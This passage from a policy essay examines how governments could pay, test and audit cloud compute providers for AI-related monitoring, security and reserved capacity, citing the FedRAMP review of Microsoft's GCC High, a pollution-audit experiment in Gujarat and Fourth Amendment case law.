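The reward and both values are per hour, and d is the number of hours of uncountable work that the worker drops for each extra hour of countable work. Suppose an hour spent completing customer files is worth $100 to the public, an hour of careful investigation is worth $300, and each extra hour on files takes half an hour away from investigation. The formula gives $100 − 0.5 × $300, or −$50, so the government should offer no reward for completed files. The model can therefore account for fixed pay even when the employer has good measures of output. If each extra hour on files took only six minutes away from investigation, the right reward would be $70.

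The argument for fixed pay depends on people doing some of the work that can't be counted without a reward. Many teachers care about their pupils, but a cloud company may not care as much about monitoring, so a flat fee could buy very little investigation unless someone tests whether the company is doing it.

Paying for each flagged customer would be worse. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers, ten of them dangerous, and the government pays $5,000 per flag. A proper investigation takes 100 hours and costs $11,800, so the provider would lose money on each one. Copying an automated alert into a report takes four hours and costs $472. If the provider flags all 1,000 customers this way, it collects $5 million, spends $472,000 and misses no dangerous customer, but 99% of its flags are useless. If officials then spend ten hours on each flag, at the Department of Commerce's rate of $102.30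 an hour, the government pays another $1.0 million.

Penalties can have a similar effect. Banks risk large fines for failing to report suspicious transactions but risk little by reporting too many. The economist Előd Takáts argued in a 2011 paper on money laundering that this leads them to "cry wolf", filing so many reports that the important ones are hard to find.

A flat fee combined with tests avoids two problems with paying only for flags that turn out to be correct. If one customer in 100 is dangerous, the provider has to investigate 100 to find one, so the reward for a correct flag would have to be at least $1.18 million. A reward that large would also give the provider a strong reason to exaggerate its evidence.

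### Tests for monitoring, security and reserve

The best way to check monitoring is probably with seeded test cases, which are fake problems that the payer plants to see whether the provider finds them. Airports already do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A government could open cloud accounts through shell companies with hidden owners and see whether the provider traces them. It should also plant some harmless accounts that look slightly odd, because otherwise a provider that flags everyone would get a perfect score.

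Faking a huge training run would be expensive. Carrying out 10^26 operations on H100s would cost more than $200 million at September 2026 rents, even if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. For a cheaper test, inspectors could place an order without carrying out the run and see whether the sales team reports it. To test workload classification, they could feed the software recorded power and network measurements from a real training run.

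Small tests measure a provider's success rate only roughly. If a provider catches 16 of 20 seeded cases, its true success rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If it catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. Analysts may also learn what the fake accounts look like, so an independent investigator should reopen the cases of a random sample of real customers that the provider cleared.

The equivalent check for security is an independent attack exercise, in which hired hackers try to steal a decoy file that stands in for model weights. Since January 2025, EU law has required financial companies selected by regulators to undergo a broadly similar exercise at least every three years. The payer should choose the attackers and decide what they may attack, since otherwise the provider could keep them away from its weakest systems.

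A successful theft proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less, because ten hackers working for three months can't show what would happen in the far larger attack that the SL5 draft assumes. Paying the provider a large bonus whenever the attackers fail would therefore be a mistake. It makes more sense to measure how quickly the guards and software detected the attackers, then require the provider to fix the weaknesses they found and face a second attempt.

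Reserved compute needs to be tested by activating it without warning. There is little evidence on how well this works for computing, but the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which reviews cloud services for US government agencies, runs a much simpler readiness test on cloud companies. In 2025, its messages about an emergency cybersecurity directive failed to reach many providers because their inboxes were badly maintained, so it introduced a quarterly test. According to FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026), the first test went to all 635 listed services on March 9.

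In July, FedRAMP (2026) reported that 652 services had responded and ten had failed. Officials had emailed those ten up to five times and asked the services' government customers to help find a contact. The most common mistake was an inbox that rejected mail from outside the company.

This is good evidence that regular testing can find basic failures, though answering an email is about the easiest thing a provider could have to do. ExecutiveGov reports that FedRAMP also has to announce the tests at least ten business days ahead. That does little harm when the test is an email, but a provider that had secretly rented out reserved machines could use the notice to get them back.

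### Confirming what the machines did

A payer may also want direct evidence from the hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, covers methods for checking large AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three of these methods could help confirm that a provider delivered what it sold.

Power metering is the simplest check. The example cluster draws about 5 megawatts when busy, so if it is supposed to be idle and a meter shows 4 megawatts for a week, someone is using it. Ordinary meters can already detect this, provided nobody tampers with them.

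Power readings are much less useful for finding out what busy machines are doing. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the computing a customer declares with the total that a site's power use implies. A gap could mean undeclared work. But inspectors would need to know how efficiently each job should run, which researchers can't yet estimate reliably. On a 100-megawatt site, a 10% error could hide a job twice the size of the example cluster.

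In a typical attestation design, each chip contains a secret key from the factory and uses it to sign a statement about what it is and which software it started with. The payer can check the signature remotely. This could confirm that a provider had supplied the accelerators in the contract instead of older ones, but it wouldn't reveal chips that the provider had left off the list.

Nvidia already sells chips with some of these features, which it calls Confidential Computing. Proving exactly which program ran is harder, especially if the chip's owner is trying to hide it. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem and warn that states may not trust each other's chip suppliers. Older chips without security features might need to be replaced.

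The last method is to re-run part of the work. The provider saves its progress at regular intervals, and an inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the calculations on a trusted computer and compares the results. If a fraction f of the intervals are false and the inspector checks n of them, then:

Chance of finding at least one false interval = 1 − (1 − f)^n

When 5% are false, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding one. When only 1% are false, the inspector needs 299.

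The calculation assumes that a false interval always fails the check. Repeating an AI computation can give slightly different results, so an inspector has to accept small differences, and a dishonest provider might hide something within them. The provider might also design data that passes the check. Researchers are still looking for tests that would detect this.

The Institute for Progress describes a more speculative idea, in which a trusted AI system inspects confidential records, reports only whether the company broke the rules, and then erases its memory.

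Whistleblowers are a more readily available source of evidence. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as relatively simple and ready to use, although their success depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. The paper is mostly about rival states, which may try very hard to hide a violation. A company that overcharges on a monitoring contract has less to gain and fewer ways to silence its staff, so imperfect methods may be good enough for deciding whether to pay.

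### When the monitor has a stake in the customer

These checks matter more when the provider doesn't want to find anything. The largest cloud companies sell computing to AI developers, invest in some of them and compete with others, so they have a stake in what monitoring finds.

A monitoring fee is tiny compared with these interests. A developer that rents a whole 100-megawatt site pays about $2.4 billion a year, roughly 4,000 times the $590,000 fee in the monitoring example. If the provider also owned 10% of a developer worth $100 billion, a report of wrongdoing that cut the developer's value by 5% would cost the provider $500 million, more than any plausible monitoring fee could offset.

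When the developer is a rival, the provider has the opposite temptation. It could delay the rival's training run with unnecessary questions, or use its monitoring records to work out when the rival's next model was coming.

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator proposes splitting cloud companies from their AI businesses. This would remove much of the conflict, but it would be a far larger reform than a monitoring contract. A smaller step is to send usage records straight to the government, so no manager at the provider can decide what to leave out. An outside company could investigate any customer that the provider partly owns or competes with. The payer could also check whether the provider takes longer to report its business partners than its other customers.

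### FedRAMP and Microsoft

FedRAMP has faced both auditors with conflicts of interest and a shortage of staff. ProPublica investigated FedRAMP's long dispute with Microsoft using internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

Microsoft wanted approval for GCC High, a version of its Office software for sensitive government data. In 2020, FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. They said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. After three years, 480 hours of review and 18 technical meetings, the reviewers still didn't have the diagrams, and FedRAMP ended the review.

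A new director restarted the review of Microsoft's GCC High in 2024. The new team managed to examine only two of the product's many services. It found fundamental problems, including with how quickly Microsoft fixed flaws, and said it could not confidently assess the system's overall security. FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway that December, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks.

The main reason was that agencies were already using the product. The rules had allowed this during the review, and by 2024 a refusal would have disrupted several agencies. The Justice Department, which had approved the product for its own use in 2020, pressed FedRAMP to finish the review. The official who led that effort joined Microsoft in 2025, and Microsoft says the hiring was unrelated to it.

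Microsoft had also hired and paid the outside assessors, as the rules required. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two of these firms, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted that they couldn't get enough information from Microsoft to assess the product properly. ProPublica reports that both recommended it anyway. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns in confidence, because they might not want to upset their clients.

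The companies dispute much of this. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, and its negotiator blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for the diagrams. In *Built on Trust*, Microsoft vice president Lorimer (2026) calls the reporting flawed and says that approval followed an exhaustive review and that such conditions are normal. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully check. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, says the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards.

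Microsoft's complaint about the diagrams is weaker because FedRAMP had given it a template. However, ProPublica's evidence shows only that the reviewers couldn't tell whether GCC High was secure.

At the Department of Commerce's rate for officials, 480 hours of review would cost about $49,000, which is very little for a product used across the government. A large cloud company can easily outlast FedRAMP, which now has roughly two dozen employees and a yearly budget of $10 million, or around $15,000 for each service in July's inbox test.

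FedRAMP has since made its process faster. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the new system measures security with set indicators instead of written descriptions. By November 2026, nearly 100 products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic. Indicators are easier for a small team to check, but by Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument, providers will work hardest on whatever is measured, so FedRAMP also needs some attack exercises.

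### Who should pay the auditor

An auditor paid by the provider costs the government nothing and can start quickly, but it risks losing the client if its report is too critical. A government can remove that risk by paying the auditor itself. The auditor's work then depends on public funding, which can shrink quickly, as FedRAMP's staff and budget cuts show.

With a pooled fund, every provider contributes and an independent body uses the money to hire and assign auditors, so no provider can choose a lenient auditor or threaten to stop paying a strict one.

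Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a version of this in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other teams repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories went on to pollute less.

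The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fund, because it changed several things at once, including giving auditors a bonus for accuracy in the second year. It is also much harder for a second team to repeat a judgment about a cloud company's security than to measure a chimney again a few weeks later.

Even so, the evidence for a pooled fund is better than the evidence for the alternatives, and it seems the best choice for auditing compute providers. The main difficulty would be finding enough auditors. If only three firms could assess a highly secure data center, and all of them sold consulting to cloud companies, assigning them at random would achieve little. The fund should therefore bar its auditors from selling other services to the companies they check.

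### Does payment turn a provider into a government agent?

Monitoring paid for by the US government could also violate the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. The amendment doesn't apply to a private company that searches its customers' files for its own reasons. But if the company is acting for the government, the search has to meet the same standard as a police search, which often means getting a warrant. Otherwise a court may refuse to admit the evidence.

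Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, considers when compute providers might count as government agents. She reasons largely from cases about online companies that scan for images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires these companies to report any such images they find, but not to search for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent, partly because no law compelled it to scan. Another court accepted Facebook's statement that it had an independent business purpose for scanning.

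Courts in different parts of the country apply different tests. Some ask whether the government knew about the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own ends. Others look at whether the government compelled the search.

Lu thinks the Fourth Amendment probably doesn't protect the usage records that providers keep for billing, but probably does protect a customer's encrypted data. Lu also thinks the Department of Commerce's 2024 proposal would not have turned providers into government agents, because it required them to report what they knew, not to search for more information. A law that made them open encrypted training data would be much riskier.

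Officials might need a warrant to examine the data behind a training run that only a classifier had flagged. Two appeals courts have held that officials needed a warrant to open files that software had flagged but no employee had viewed. Two others have allowed such searches without one.

Payment probably makes a court more likely to treat the provider as a government agent, although it wouldn't settle the question alone. In *United States v. Walther* (1981), the source of one of the main tests, an airline employee opened a suspicious case hoping for a reward from federal drug agents, who had paid him for information before. The court treated this as a government search. A contract that ordered and paid for a particular kind of search would look even more like one. The provider could reply that it also wanted to protect its own network, but that would be hard to believe if it started searching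 only when the contract began.

The safest approach is to pay providers for keeping usage records and to require a warrant for anything encrypted. Paying per flag would be a bad idea here too, because it resembles the reward in *Walther*. Clear notice to customers might also help, since some courts, but not all, treat detailed terms of service as consent to a search.

Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write decryption software would violate its right to free speech. That objection would be much weaker against a voluntary contract, because the provider could refuse it.

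### After a failed check

The mildest sanction is to withhold part of the fee. A government could hold back 20% of each quarter's monitoring payment, or $29,500 in the $590,000 example, until the provider passes that quarter's tests.

The test has to allow for bad luck. With 20 seeded cases and a pass mark of 16, a provider that normally catches 90% of problems would fail about 4% of the time, while one that catches only 60% would pass about 5% of the time. Requiring a second test before any harsher sanction would protect good providers, since the 90% provider would fail twice in a row only about once in 500 times.

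Withholding payment is too weak to deter deliberate corner-cutting. In the fixed-price example, rushing the customer checks saved the provider $177,000 a year. If an audit has a one-in-four chance of catching this, the provider must lose more than $708,000 when caught for the penalty to deter it, which is more than its entire fee for the year. The contract should therefore let the government reclaim earlier payments too.

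For reserved compute, repayment should cover the period since the provider last passed a test, unless the provider can show when the fault began. For an idle example cluster with quarterly drills, the repayment could be up to $11.2 million.

Security failures should carry lighter penalties at first. If a provider had to repay a year's fees whenever hired hackers got in, it would resist realistic tests and might hide real break-ins. It should lose money for failing to fix a weakness on time, and much more for concealing one. Under the False Claims Act, the US government can already recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly makes false claims for payment. Whistleblowers can bring these cases and keep a share of the money.

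Loss of accreditation is the most severe sanction, and it should come with a deadline. FedRAMP gave the ten services that failed July's test about two weeks to submit a corrective plan and until the end of August to carry it out. Any that missed the first deadline would lose their certification the next day. FedRAMP allows a longer grace period for its new rules on finding and fixing software flaws. Services that don't yet comply can stay certified under a corrective plan until March 7, 2027, but every agency receives a notice about it.

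The threat to revoke accreditation is credible only if customers can manage without the provider, and by 2024 several agencies could not easily have given up Microsoft's GCC High. A government should limit how much it relies on a service before accrediting it, and keep a second accredited provider available. If only one site were secure enough to hold a dangerous model, revoking its accreditation would leave the government with nowhere to move the model.
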